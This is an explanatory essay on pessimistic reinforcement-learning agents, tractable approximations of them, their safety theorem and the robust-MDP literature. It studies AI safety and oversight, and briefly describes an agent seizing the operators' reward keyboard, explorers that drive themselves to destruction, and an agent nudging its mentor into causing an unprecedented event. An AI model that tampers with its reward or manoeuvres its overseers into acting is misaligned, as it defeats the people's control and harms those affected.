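# Tractable approximations of pessimistic agents: do their safety guarantees survive in practice?

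## What is a pessimistic agent, and why might an approximation lose its safety?

A pessimistic agent is a reinforcement learner that judges each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible, and follows the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Designers cannot forbid every bad outcome, because in a complicated world nobody can list them all. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) defined an idealized agent that is cautious without such a list. They proved that, given certain assumptions and enough pessimism, the agent will very probably never cause anything that has not happened before.

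The pessimistic agent is tractable only when its set of hypotheses about the world is very simple. For larger sets, engineers have to build an approximation, and the safety proof covers only the original agent. Whether the approximation is also safe is an open question, and a small example shows why.

### The vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action at each timestep and receives an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to work out which actions lead to high reward. A policy is a rule that gives the next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The value of a policy is its expected long-run reward, with later rewards counting for less. If γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the value is the expectation of (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …), where r₁, r₂, r₃, … are the successive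 rewards. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions. In current machine learning the term usually means one learned predictor, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a predictor good enough for the task may not be good enough for safety. A pessimistic agent holds many world-models. It starts with a prior, which gives each model a probability, or weight. It then uses Bayes' rule to update these weights into a posterior, according to how much probability each model gave to what actually happened. If two models have made the same predictions about everything so far, the ratio between their weights stays the same as in the prior.

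### Three world-models and two actions

Suppose a delivery robot can take a road it has driven hundreds of times or drive across a frozen lake, which it has never done. Three world-models still fit its experience.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the road | Value of the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ice holds and saves a lot of time | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B: the ice holds but is slow going | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
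| C: the ice breaks and the robot is lost | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0 |

All three models make the same predictions about the road, because models that got the road wrong have lost their weight. Their predictions about the ice differ, and more trips along the road will never resolve that difference.

An agent that maximizes expected reward compares the average reward of each option. The road is worth 0.60 and the ice is worth 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.873, so the robot drives onto the ice.

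Cohen and Hutter's agent adds world-models to a considered set, starting with the most probable under its posterior, until their total weight exceeds a pessimism parameter, β. A plan's pessimistic value is its lowest value under any model in that set, and the agent picks the plan with the highest pessimistic value.

At β = 0.95, model A doesn't have enough weight alone, but A and B together weigh 0.99, so the agent considers only those two. Their worst case is 0.70 for the ice and 0.60 for the road, so this robot also drives onto the ice. Being "95% pessimistic", in the paper's terminology, doesn't change its decision. At β = 0.995, a weight of 0.99 is not enough, so the agent must also include model C. The worst case for the ice then drops to 0, and the robot takes the road.

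The switch happens at exactly β = 0.99 because that is where model C enters or leaves the considered set. The ice is equally thin whatever the value of β, so the robot's safety depends entirely on whether the set includes model C.

With these numbers, a plain expected-reward maximizer would choose the road over the lake only if the disaster scored below −27.3. Rohin Shah made a similar point about an earlier method, Inverse Reward Design, in a comment on the post in which Cohen announced the agent, michaelcohen (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. When an agent using that method meets a lava tile it has never seen, it infers only that the tile's reward is uncertain. The expected reward is still 0, so the agent has no reason to go around the lava unless it also plans with an aversion to risk.

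Model C's one percent measures ignorance, not a one percent chance of bad luck. Statisticians call such ignorance epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and call randomness aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a gambler choosing between roulette wheels without knowing how any of them works. Each spin is random, but the gambler could learn how the wheels work by gathering information.

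This kind of pessimism guards only against ignorance. Suppose all three models agreed that the ice breaks by chance on one crossing in a hundred, and that the crossing is otherwise worth 0.90. Every model would then value the crossing at 0.891, so the worst case would be the same, and the robot would drive onto the lake at any β. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the distinction between ignorance and chance is clear only within a given model, since a coin toss counts as random only until someone knows the coin's full physical state. A practical method that attributes the danger of thin ice to chance will not be cautious about it.

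### Why the robot should not just test the ice

The agent could test model C by crossing the ice once. If the ice held, the agent could rule that model out. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents explore in much this way, trying even actions that look poor in case they turn out well. The theory commonly assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake.

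Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell from its experience which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions or outside help.

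Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a broader result about asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the value of the best policy available from its current situation. This standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a trap where nothing it does matters still meets it. Even so, they show that under one assumption about the true environment, any asymptotically optimal agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

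If the agent has performed some stunt ten times, everything it has seen also fits a second world that matches the real one until the eleventh performance, then gives the maximum reward forever. If the agent never performed the stunt again, it would fall short of optimal forever in that second world, and its guarantee rules that out for every computable world. So it must perform the stunt an eleventh time and, by the same reasoning, infinitely many times. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

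If an agent keeps trying something that has at least a probability ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. If ε is one percent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 percent. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation because they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others.

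The "No Heaven" assumption is that, in the true environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. An agent that had found such a course of action could stop exploring. The result also holds without this assumption for every asymptotically optimal agent known when the paper was written.

The theorem describes behavior in the limit, so it doesn't specify when the accident will happen, and it applies only to agents with the guarantee. An agent that maximizes expected reward under its posterior may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile, and Cohen and colleagues work through a case where it does. Whether that agent avoids traps depends on its prior, as Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The theorem therefore allows for safe agents, but in a dangerous world no agent can be guaranteed both to find the best policy in every possible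 environment and to survive the search.

The usual remedy is to have a mentor explore instead of the agent. A mentor is a trusted human, or a policy already known to be safe, that can choose an action in the agent's place. Handing a decision to the mentor is called deferral. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert or recognize every danger. For example, a driver who has never gone near the lake will keep the robot off it without knowing how thick the ice is.

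Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor and otherwise maximizes expected reward. They used a 10 × 10 grid where each cell held an inescapable trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random among the other cells. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

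That is a toy test, and Mentee is not pessimistic. It explores safely, but when it chooses its own actions, it relies on the same kind of average that was 0.873 for the ice. Cohen and Hutter's agent adds pessimism to those choices. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better, and also whenever every available plan has a worst case of zero.

### What an approximation can lose

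At β = 0.995 the robot is safe only because its considered set includes model C. A realistic agent would have far too many models to list, so engineers replace the posterior with something they can compute. One common choice is an ensemble, in which engineers train several models separately for the same task and use the disagreement among them as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If five models were independent draws from the robot's posterior, the chance that model C was among them would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent.

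Small errors in the weights can cause the same failure. Suppose an approximate calculation gives model C a weight of 0.004 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to model A. A and B together then weigh 0.996, which is enough to satisfy β = 0.995 without C. The program leaves C out and the robot drives onto the ice, even though β hasn't changed and the program still looks pessimistic.

Cohen and Hutter hoped that tractable approximations "may preserve these results in practice, or perhaps even in theory". Cohen was warier in his forum post, where he expected the most powerful approximations to replace proper Bayesian reasoning and exhaustive planning with state-of-the-art AI. He thought it possible that nobody would manage this "without ruining the safety results". Six years later, Ebtekar and Cohen's new idealized agent was not computable either, and they left computable approximations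 to future work.

Asking whether the safety survives means asking several things, and an approximation can do well on one and badly on another.

A safety theorem about the ideal pessimistic agent is a reason to try building an approximation, but it doesn't cover the approximation itself, which uses only a handful of models and an imperfect planner. The approximation has a guarantee only if someone proves one for it under assumptions that it meets.

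Good test results are evidence that an approximation of a pessimistic agent is safe, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A thousand independent trials without an accident are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an accident rate as high as about 0.3 percent, and that figure applies only to situations like the ones in the trials. A pessimistic agent is supposed to avoid events that have never happened, and a test suite is unlikely to contain many of those. Ebtekar and Cohen ask for experiments on the trade-off between performance and safety. They also ask for theory, partly to predict whether a good experimental result will generalize.

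A robot that always defers is as safe as its mentor but adds nothing. For example, suppose 0.0001 of model A's weight goes instead to a model D, which predicts that both the road and the ice will collapse tomorrow. Past data cannot count against D, because it agrees with the other models up to today. At β = 0.99995, D enters the considered set, so every plan has a worst case of zero and the robot defers to its mentor. Tomorrow's drive will refute D, but not a variant that predicts the collapse a day later. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later forum post by Cohen, describes this as a graceful failure and suggests limiting it by adding training data, being pessimistic only about chosen questions, or making far-fetched models too complex to qualify. The failure is graceful as long as nobody responds by lowering β so that the robot acts on its own again. Cohen had written in 2020 that he did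 not know how useful the agent would be when it was pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety.

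## What exactly has been proved about the ideal agent?

Cohen and Hutter proved two kinds of theorem about their agent in a paper at the 2020 Conference on Learning Theory. The performance theorems show that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help more and more rarely. The safety theorem limits the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause a given event. The proofs assume very little about the environment, which may contain traps and may depend on everything that has happened so far, but they assume much more about the agent's prior and computing power.

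### What the agent does at each step

The agent starts with a model class that is countable, meaning that one could number the world-models 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Every world-model has a prior weight above zero. The agent also holds a collection of mentor-models, each of which is a guess at the mentor's policy, and it updates their weights only from steps at which the mentor chose the action. At every timestep it goes through the same procedure:

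1. It forms the considered set for its β and picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Call that value Y.
2. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight, and calculates the value X of following that mentor-model in that world.
3. It draws a positive random number Z, for example from anywhere between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, it defers to the mentor. Otherwise it takes the first action of its own policy.

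In the delivery robot example at β = 0.995, Y is 0.60, the value of the road. Suppose the robot draws model A, in which the ice holds and saves a lot of time, and a mentor-model that drives across the lake. X is then 0.90, and the robot defers if Z is below 0.30, which has a 15 percent chance. If it draws a mentor-model that keeps to the road, X is 0.60 and it never defers, because Z is always above zero.

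Under this rule, the agent judges its own plan by the worst case and the mentor's plan by a random draw from the posterior, so that a promising but untested idea can still be tried as long as the mentor is the one to try it. Exploring through such draws is a well-known method that statisticians call Thompson sampling.

### Performance in the long run

The first performance result is that, with probability 1, for any margin, however small, there is a time after which the agent's own policy is never worth less than the mentor's by more than that margin. The second is that the probability that the agent defers to the mentor approaches 0. Both results assume that the world-models include the true environment and that the mentor-models include the mentor's true policy.

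Cohen and Hutter first show that every world-model either loses all its weight in the limit or comes to agree with the truth about what follows from the agent's actual behavior. Eventually, all the models the agent considers predict well for the actions that the agent and mentor take, though they may still be wrong about actions that neither takes.

Suppose the mentor's policy remained clearly better than the agent's. The true world-model and the true mentor-model never lose all their weight, so the agent would keep sampling them and deferring to the mentor. While the mentor was in control, the models the agent considers would come to predict accurately what the mentor's policy earns over the next step, then over the next two steps, and so on. Any remaining advantage would have to come from rewards ever further in the future. Discounting makes such rewards negligible, so the advantage cannot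 last.

These results hold in the limit and don't specify how long the agent takes to get there. Ebtekar and Cohen, whose redesign aims to improve on the 2020 agent, count the missing rates among its weaknesses. The performance theorem also gives no protection against disaster, because it compares the agent with the mentor starting from whatever situation the agent is in. If the robot has already sunk its own hardware in the lake, the mentor could do no better from there, so the robot still meets the standard.

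The operators also can't count on eventually doing without the mentor. The theorem shows that the probability of deferral approaches 0, which is weaker than Rohin Shah's claim, in a comment on the forum post announcing Cohen and Hutter's agent, that the agent queries the mentor finitely many times. If the probability of deferral at step t were 1/t, for example, it would approach 0, but the expected number of deferrals would be about 7.5 in the first thousand steps and 14.4 in the first million, and would grow without limit. Only the deferrals that happen because Y is 0 are certain to stop.

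### The safety theorem and the catastrophe twin

In the safety theorem, an event is a set of histories that each end with an action. The event happens when the latest action completes one of those histories. "The robot drives onto the ice" is an event in this sense. Write E for the event, μ for the true environment and w(μ) for its prior weight. Cohen and Hutter call their result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem:

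P(the agent itself never makes E happen for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ))

Here c_E is a positive number that depends on the event. The probability covers the agent's whole lifetime, and it approaches 1 as β approaches 1. If E does happen, the mentor probably took the action that first caused it.

The designers don't have to define E. They only need an upper limit on the computation required to recognize it, so that they can choose a large enough model class. If the class contains every world-model that uses on the order of t³ operations for its first t predictions, the theorem covers events that a program can recognize with about t² operations at step t, since t such checks add up to about t³. Cohen gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of E in the post on his and Hutter's agent.

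The proof relies on one world-model, which we can call the catastrophe twin of the true environment. The twin matches the true environment until E happens, then predicts a reward of zero forever. In the robot's table, model C is roughly the twin of model A for the event of driving onto the ice. The twin's forecast is usually false, but the agent has no data that could count against it.

Until E happens, the twin and the true environment assign the same probabilities to everything the agent sees, so the ratio between their weights stays at its prior value, c_E.

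If the twin's posterior weight is greater than 1 − β, the twin must be in the considered set, because all the models outside the set together weigh less than 1 − β. Under the twin, a plan whose next action causes E is worth 0, so the plan's pessimistic value is also 0. If any plan has a pessimistic value above 0, the agent prefers it. If none does, Y is 0 and the mentor chooses the action. Either way, the agent doesn't cause E.

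The agent can go wrong only if the twin's weight drops to 1 − β or below while E is still unprecedented. Since the ratio is fixed, the true environment's weight would have to drop by the same factor. A run of misleading observations could cause this, so the last part of the proof bounds the probability of such a run.

Suppose the true model and one rival each have a weight of 0.5. The true model gives a dry morning a probability of 0.8, and the rival gives it 0.4. After a dry morning, the true model's weight is 2/3, and 1 divided by that weight is 1.5. After a wet morning, the weight is 1/4 and its inverse is 4. Because the true model is correct, mornings are dry with probability 0.8, so the expected inverse is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as at the start.

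A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Doob's inequality states that the probability that a non-negative martingale ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If it did so more often, a gambler could buy a share in it, sell only after a c-fold rise, and make money on average from a fair bet. Applied to the reciprocal of the true environment's weight, the inequality implies that the probability of the weight ever falling to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same inequality to keep the true theory inside a set of plausible theories, and derives from that set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

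The twin's prior weight is c_E·w(μ). To fall to 1 − β, it must shrink by a factor of c_E·w(μ)/(1 − β). The probability of that is at most (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)), which is the term in the theorem.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Everything depends on how 1 − β compares with the twin's prior weight.

| Twin's prior weight | β | Highest probability of failure that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | no information |
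| 0.01 | 0.995 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | no information |
| 0.000001 | 0.99999999 | 1% |

If the twin's prior weight is one in a million, the designers need 1 − β to be at most 10⁻⁸ to keep the probability of failure to 1 percent. At β = 0.95, the bound gives no information unless the twin's prior weight exceeds 0.05.

The second row applies to the robot if we treat the weights in its table as a prior and model A as the truth. At β = 0.995 the robot stays off the ice today, but the bound allows a 50 percent chance that it will drive onto the ice at some point, because misleading observations might halve model C's weight. If the three models will always agree about the road, driving on it can't change their weights, so the actual risk is zero. The bound can therefore greatly overstate the risk.

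A twin's weight depends on the prior, and the theorem allows any prior that gives every model some weight. Ebtekar and Cohen use a common one, in which each additional bit in a model's description halves its weight. Under that prior, a twin that takes 20 bits more to describe than the true environment has a c_E of about one in a million. A rule for recognizing human extinction from an agent's raw observations would surely take more than 20 bits. If it took 100 bits, 1 − β would have to be at most about 8 × 10⁻³³, even if the agent were already nearly certain of the truth.

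Training can improve w(μ) but not c_E. Cohen and Hutter point out that w(μ) is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the mentor could take the first N actions and the resulting posterior could serve as the new prior. Suppose the twin's weight of one in a million comes from a w(μ) of 0.001 and a c_E of 0.001. If the mentor's actions rule out nearly every rival and raise w(μ) close to 1, the twin's weight rises to about 0.001, and the designers can relax 1 − β from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. No amount of this training changes c_E, because the twin and the true environment make the same predictions at every step of it. If the mentor does cause E during training, the data rule out the twin, but then E is no longer unprecedented.

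On the other hand, the risk doesn't add up over different events. The guarantee can fail only if the true environment's weight drops by a large amount. If it doesn't, the considered set contains the twins of all events whose c_E is above a given level at the same time. The designers need β to be high enough for the most complicated event they worry about, but they don't have to divide the 1 percent among thousands of possible catastrophes.

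Cohen and Hutter also offer an informal reason to think that a lower β might prevent some disasters. Suppose an agent's operators enter its rewards on a keyboard. One world-model predicts reward from how satisfied the operators are, and another predicts it from which keys are pressed. Both fit the data. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right, but a pessimistic agent that considers both would assign the seizure no more value than the first model predicts, which is presumably very little. The first model is a natural hypothesis and could have a lot of weight, so the agent would not need an extreme β to include it. Cohen thought that much lower values would be enough for this kind of behavior. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as motivation and recommend taking the worry more seriously than the reassurance.

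### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers an event only until it first happens. If the mentor once clipped a parked car and the rewards continued, the twin that predicted zero reward after such a collision has lost all its weight. The theorem then no longer limits how often the agent clips parked cars. The designers could count "a second collision" as a new event with its own twin, but that twin is usually harder to describe and so has less weight. In Ebtekar and Cohen's redesign, the pessimism needed to prevent the nth occurrence of an event grows slightly faster than n.

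The theorem also applies to good and bad events alike. A first collision and a first cure for a disease both have twins, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves both to the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the same drawback in their own agent, which would avoid an outcome that required it to perform better than any of its mentors could.

The choice of event also matters, because the theorem is about actions that immediately cause an event. Suppose the designers choose the event "the robot acts after its sensors have recorded that the ice broke". The robot may drive onto the lake without causing that event. Once the ice has broken, every action would cause it, so every plan has a pessimistic value of 0 and the robot defers. By then the robot is already sinking, even though the theorem's guarantee has held. A more useful event would be "the robot takes an action that will probably lead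 to the ice breaking". The theorem can cover that event too, as Cohen notes in the post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, but recognizing it may take more computation than the model class allows.

With enough pessimism, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would have zero probability of taking, provided that a program in the allowed class can recognize such actions. However, Cohen and Hutter found a counterexample showing that such an agent does not always become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1.

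In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 0.75. The agent must eventually have a value of at least 0.75 at every step. Alternating between heads and tails would not be enough, because discounting makes the next reward count the most, so the agent's value would fall below 0.75 whenever tails came next. The agent therefore has to choose heads more than half the time in the long run, for any β.

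Suppose an observer starts at even odds and tries to decide whether the choices come from a fair coin or one slightly biased towards heads. Let E be the event that the observer becomes 99 percent certain of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, E would have probability at most 1/99, again by Doob's inequality. When the pessimistic agent is running, E happens with probability 1.

This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, because the theorem makes an exception for the mentor's actions. If the model class contains the twin for E and β is high enough, the agent probably won't choose the final heads that convinces the observer. Since E happens anyway, that heads probably comes from the mentor's coin. The agent brings the record to within one heads of convincing the observer, and an ordinary flip by the mentor supplies it. A mentor who would cause E about 1 percent of the time when working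 alone causes it almost every time when working with the agent.

That makes the requirement of a safe mentor stricter than it first appears. The mentor has to act safely in situations that the agent has created, including some that the mentor would hardly ever have reached alone. Ebtekar and Cohen list this as something to study, because each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies. Replying to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen correctly wrote that the mentor only needs to act safely and doesn't need to know what is safe. He also correctly added that another result in the paper holds whatever the mentor is like. With the same probability as in the safety theorem, causing an unprecedented E is never useful to the agent, since every plan has a pessimistic value of 0 from the moment it causes E.

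An imitator can have the kind of guarantee that fails in the coin-flip example. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that deliberately underestimates the probability that its demonstrator would take each action. It takes each action with that lower probability, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act. If an event would be unlikely if the demonstrator always acted, the paper gives an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead.

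The reason to prefer a pessimistic agent is that it might do much better than its mentor. In the 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that it would, because humans very often miss patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, given what they have observed. At β = 0.99999999, however, the agent could rely only on patterns that are almost certain, and humans presumably miss fewer of those.

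### What the proof uses

The results depend on six conditions, each of which a practical approximation might break:

1. The true environment is in the model class, which is the assumption of realizability. Otherwise w(μ) is zero and the bound is empty.
2. The model class also contains the catastrophe twin for every event that the designers want to prevent. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including all world-models within a certain limit on computation, but any class that contains the necessary twins would do.
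3. The agent finds the considered set exactly. The twin may have a weight only slightly above 1 − β, so a small error in the posterior can leave it out. For a rich model class, this calculation is far too slow to run.
4. The agent plans exactly. It must find the policy with the highest pessimistic value, and it must recognize when a plan's pessimistic value is zero. A planner that overlooks the twin's zero can choose the catastrophe even though the twin is in the considered set.
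5. Real rewards always stay above some fixed positive number, while the agent still considers zero possible. The performance results need this, because otherwise the agent might go on deferring forever. The safety bound holds without it.
6. The mentor is safe. The theorem limits only what the agent causes, so E stays out of the world only if the mentor would never cause it either, in any situation where the agent might hand over control.

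## Why can the ideal agent not be run, and what must be replaced?

The safety proof needs an agent that finds its considered set exactly and then plans exactly. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for both steps in an appendix. Every instruction in it is well defined, but on a problem of realistic size it would take far longer than the age of the universe to finish.

### The search for the considered set

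The first part of the algorithm goes down the list of world-models in order of prior weight. It scores each model by multiplying its prior weight by the probability the model assigned to everything the agent has seen. A model's posterior weight is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

That sum has infinitely many terms, so the program can't finish adding it up. But no model can score more than its prior weight, which it reaches only if it predicted everything with certainty. The program therefore tracks how much prior weight it hasn't examined yet, and stops once the best models would hold more than a share β of the total even if every unexamined model had predicted perfectly.

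Randomness makes that test very hard to pass. Suppose the delivery robot's sensors add one random bit to each observation. After 100 steps, the scores of all the models add up to at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on average, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. At β = 0.995, the program typically can't stop until the unexamined models have a combined prior weight below about 4 × 10⁻³³. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior weight, the program has to examine every model with a description of up to 107 bits, and there could be about 10³² of those. Each further random bit doubles the number of models to examine, and a single camera frame contains thousands of random bits.

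An engineer would naturally keep only a few models that fit the data well, but this can leave out the catastrophe twin that the proof for an event E depends on. Until E happens, the twin fits the data no better than the true environment, and it usually takes longer to describe, so a search for simple models that fit well does not favor it.

### The search through every future

The second part of the algorithm plans ahead. With a discount factor of γ, rewards more than k steps away can change a plan's value by at most γᵏ, so the planner looks just far enough ahead for γᵏ to fall below a chosen tolerance. If γ is 0.99 and the tolerance is 0.01, the planner looks 459 steps ahead.

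The planner then builds a tree of every possible future of that length. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 branches, so the tree has 8⁴⁵⁹ leaves, or about 10⁴¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A much more short-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, plans only 44 steps ahead, but its tree still has about 5 × 10³⁹ leaves. The program repeats this search after every action.

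Nearly all of this work is for performance, not safety. In the twin, the reward drops to zero on the same step that E happens, so even a planner that looks one step ahead gives a pessimistic value of 0 to an action that causes E. Engineers could cut the horizon from 459 steps to 5, which would reduce the search tree to 32,768 leaves, and the safety argument would still work as long as the twin was in the considered set. But the robot would perform poorly, because it would assign no value to a delivery that takes ten steps.

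The proof also relies on that value being exactly 0, but a learned estimate might be 0.02. If engineers knew that no estimate was off by more than some amount e, they could make the agent defer whenever its best plan scored e or less. A plan that causes E would score at most e, so the agent would never act on it. But learned estimators rarely have a known error limit for plans that nobody has tried, and a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one whose score is too high.

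### One minimum or many

The algorithm has another problem, which has nothing to do with speed. It computes a different quantity from the one that defines the agent:

- Definition: the highest value, over all policies, of [the minimum over considered models of the policy's value].
- Algorithm: at each point in the tree, the highest value, over all actions, of [the minimum over considered models of the expected value of what comes next].

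The definition takes one minimum over models for a whole plan, so its worst case follows a single model throughout, whereas the algorithm takes a new minimum at every step, so its worst case can switch models between steps.

Suppose the robot's route through town has two stages. Model F predicts roadworks only on the first stage, and model G only on the second. A clear stage earns 0.8 and a blocked one earns 0.2, without discounting. Both models give the route an average reward of 0.5, so that is its worst case under the definition. The algorithm uses F's prediction for the first stage and G's for the second, so it values the route at 0.2. If a bypass earns 0.4 under both models, the robot should go through town according to the definition, but the algorithm sends it around.

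Neither model predicts two sets of roadworks. A robot that reached the first roadworks would know that G was wrong, but the algorithm doesn't update the considered set while it looks ahead.

Cohen and Hutter say the algorithm approximates the agent's policy to within a small tolerance, but they don't compare the two formulas. In this example, the gap stays the same however small the tolerance is.

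The step-by-step minimum is at least as pessimistic as the single minimum, because it covers every way of switching between models, including never switching, and adding options to a minimum cannot raise it.

The safety theorem only requires the twin to be in the considered set. A plan whose next action causes E then still has a worst case of 0, and the rest of the proof holds for any policy, so the bound is the same.

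The performance theorem is less secure. Its proof compares the agent's plan with the alternative of imitating the mentor for a while and then carrying on as before. It relies on the agent's plan having the highest single minimum of all plans. The algorithm's plan doesn't always have that property, as the bypass shows, so this step of the proof fails.

That doesn't show that the program would do worse than its mentor. The considered models eventually agree about what the agent and the mentor do, and switching between models that agree should make little difference, so I expect someone could repair the proof. For now, though, the program has the safety theorem but not the performance theorem. It also asks for help at least as readily as the ideal agent would in the same situation, because the mentor's plan has a lower figure to beat.

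A big advantage of the step-by-step minimum is that the program can work backwards from the end of the tree and settle each decision once. With a single minimum, the best final move may depend on which model is worst for the whole plan, so the obvious method is to compare complete policies. For a four-step plan, the tree above has 4,096 leaves, but there are 2⁸⁵ (about 4 × 10²⁵) deterministic policies.

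### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers have worked on the same trade-off for two decades in a simpler setting, the Markov decision process, where the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) is an introduction to the usual case, which has a finite number of states. The planner then needs one value for each state instead of one for each history. With 1,000 states and two actions, 459 rounds of updates take about 900 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

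A robust Markov decision process is a set of Markov decision processes with different transition probabilities, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst case over the set. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) studied this problem because small errors in those probabilities can greatly change the best policy. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), these two papers were the first to propose efficient ways to compute the worst-case updates.

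Their methods depend on an assumption called rectangularity. In its most common form, the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of those for every other state and action. Suppose the robot estimates that a road has a 0.9 probability of an on-time arrival, worth 0.8, and a 0.1 probability of a delay, worth 0.3. The road is then worth 0.75. If each probability could be off by 0.1, the worst case is a 0.8 probability of arriving on time and a 0.2 probability of a delay, which lowers the road's value to 0.70. Under rectangularity, the planner can calculate this worst case for one road without considering any other.

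Under rectangularity, the set already contains every combination of its models, so switching between models never leaves the set, and the step-by-step minimum is exact. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm in effect treats the considered set as rectangular, although the set is a list of complete hypotheses about the world.

Rectangular sets make the planner too cautious. If the wind direction is the only thing the robot doesn't know, a headwind on the way out means a tailwind on the way back, but a rectangular set allows a headwind both ways. Researchers have therefore proposed weaker versions of rectangularity. One, s-rectangularity, still treats states independently but links the actions within a state. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, explains the difference as a game against nature. In the usual version, nature sees the planner's action before choosing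 the worst probabilities, but under s-rectangularity it has to choose them first, so the planner may do best by choosing its actions at random.

Without any such assumption, the general problem is NP-hard, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. A fast method for it would therefore also solve a huge range of problems for which nobody has found one. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the worst case of a given policy is NP-hard in general. This second result doesn't automatically apply to a pessimistic agent with a short list of models, since it could evaluate a policy under each model and take the lowest result. It would still have to search through the policies.

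Complexity results from 2026 make the boundary clearer without moving it very far:

- Asadi, Montaseri and Chatterjee (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*, assume the usual rectangularity. They prove that policy iteration, a standard planning method, is efficient when the set limits either the largest error in any one probability or the sum of the errors. For some other measures of error they prove hardness results.
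- *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) confirms the trade-off: weaker forms of rectangularity give less conservative values but harder problems.
- *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of a comparison policy in the same world. Someone who finds worst-case reward too gloomy might want to minimize the worst regret instead, but that is NP-hard even with rectangularity.

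### Why this does not cover unseen failures

Cohen and Hutter object that research on robust Markov decision processes assumes the transition probabilities are roughly known in every state. Learning them requires exploring every state, including the failure states that the policy is supposed to avoid, so a fast planner for these processes is not a fast pessimistic agent.

In the road example, if "sunk in the lake" isn't on the list of states, the worst case can't assign it any probability and stays at 0.70. Engineers could add the state with a value of 0 and allow the same error of 0.1, which lowers the road's worst case to 0.67. But if they allow that error for every action, the planner must allow for a 65 percent chance of sinking within ten steps, even on roads the robot has driven hundreds of times.

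A better approach allows small errors where data is plentiful and large ones where it is scarce. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in the working paper behind their 2013 article, use an observed history to build a region that contains the unknown probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. They find a policy with the best worst case over that region. With at least the chosen confidence, the policy's actual performance is at least as good as that worst case.

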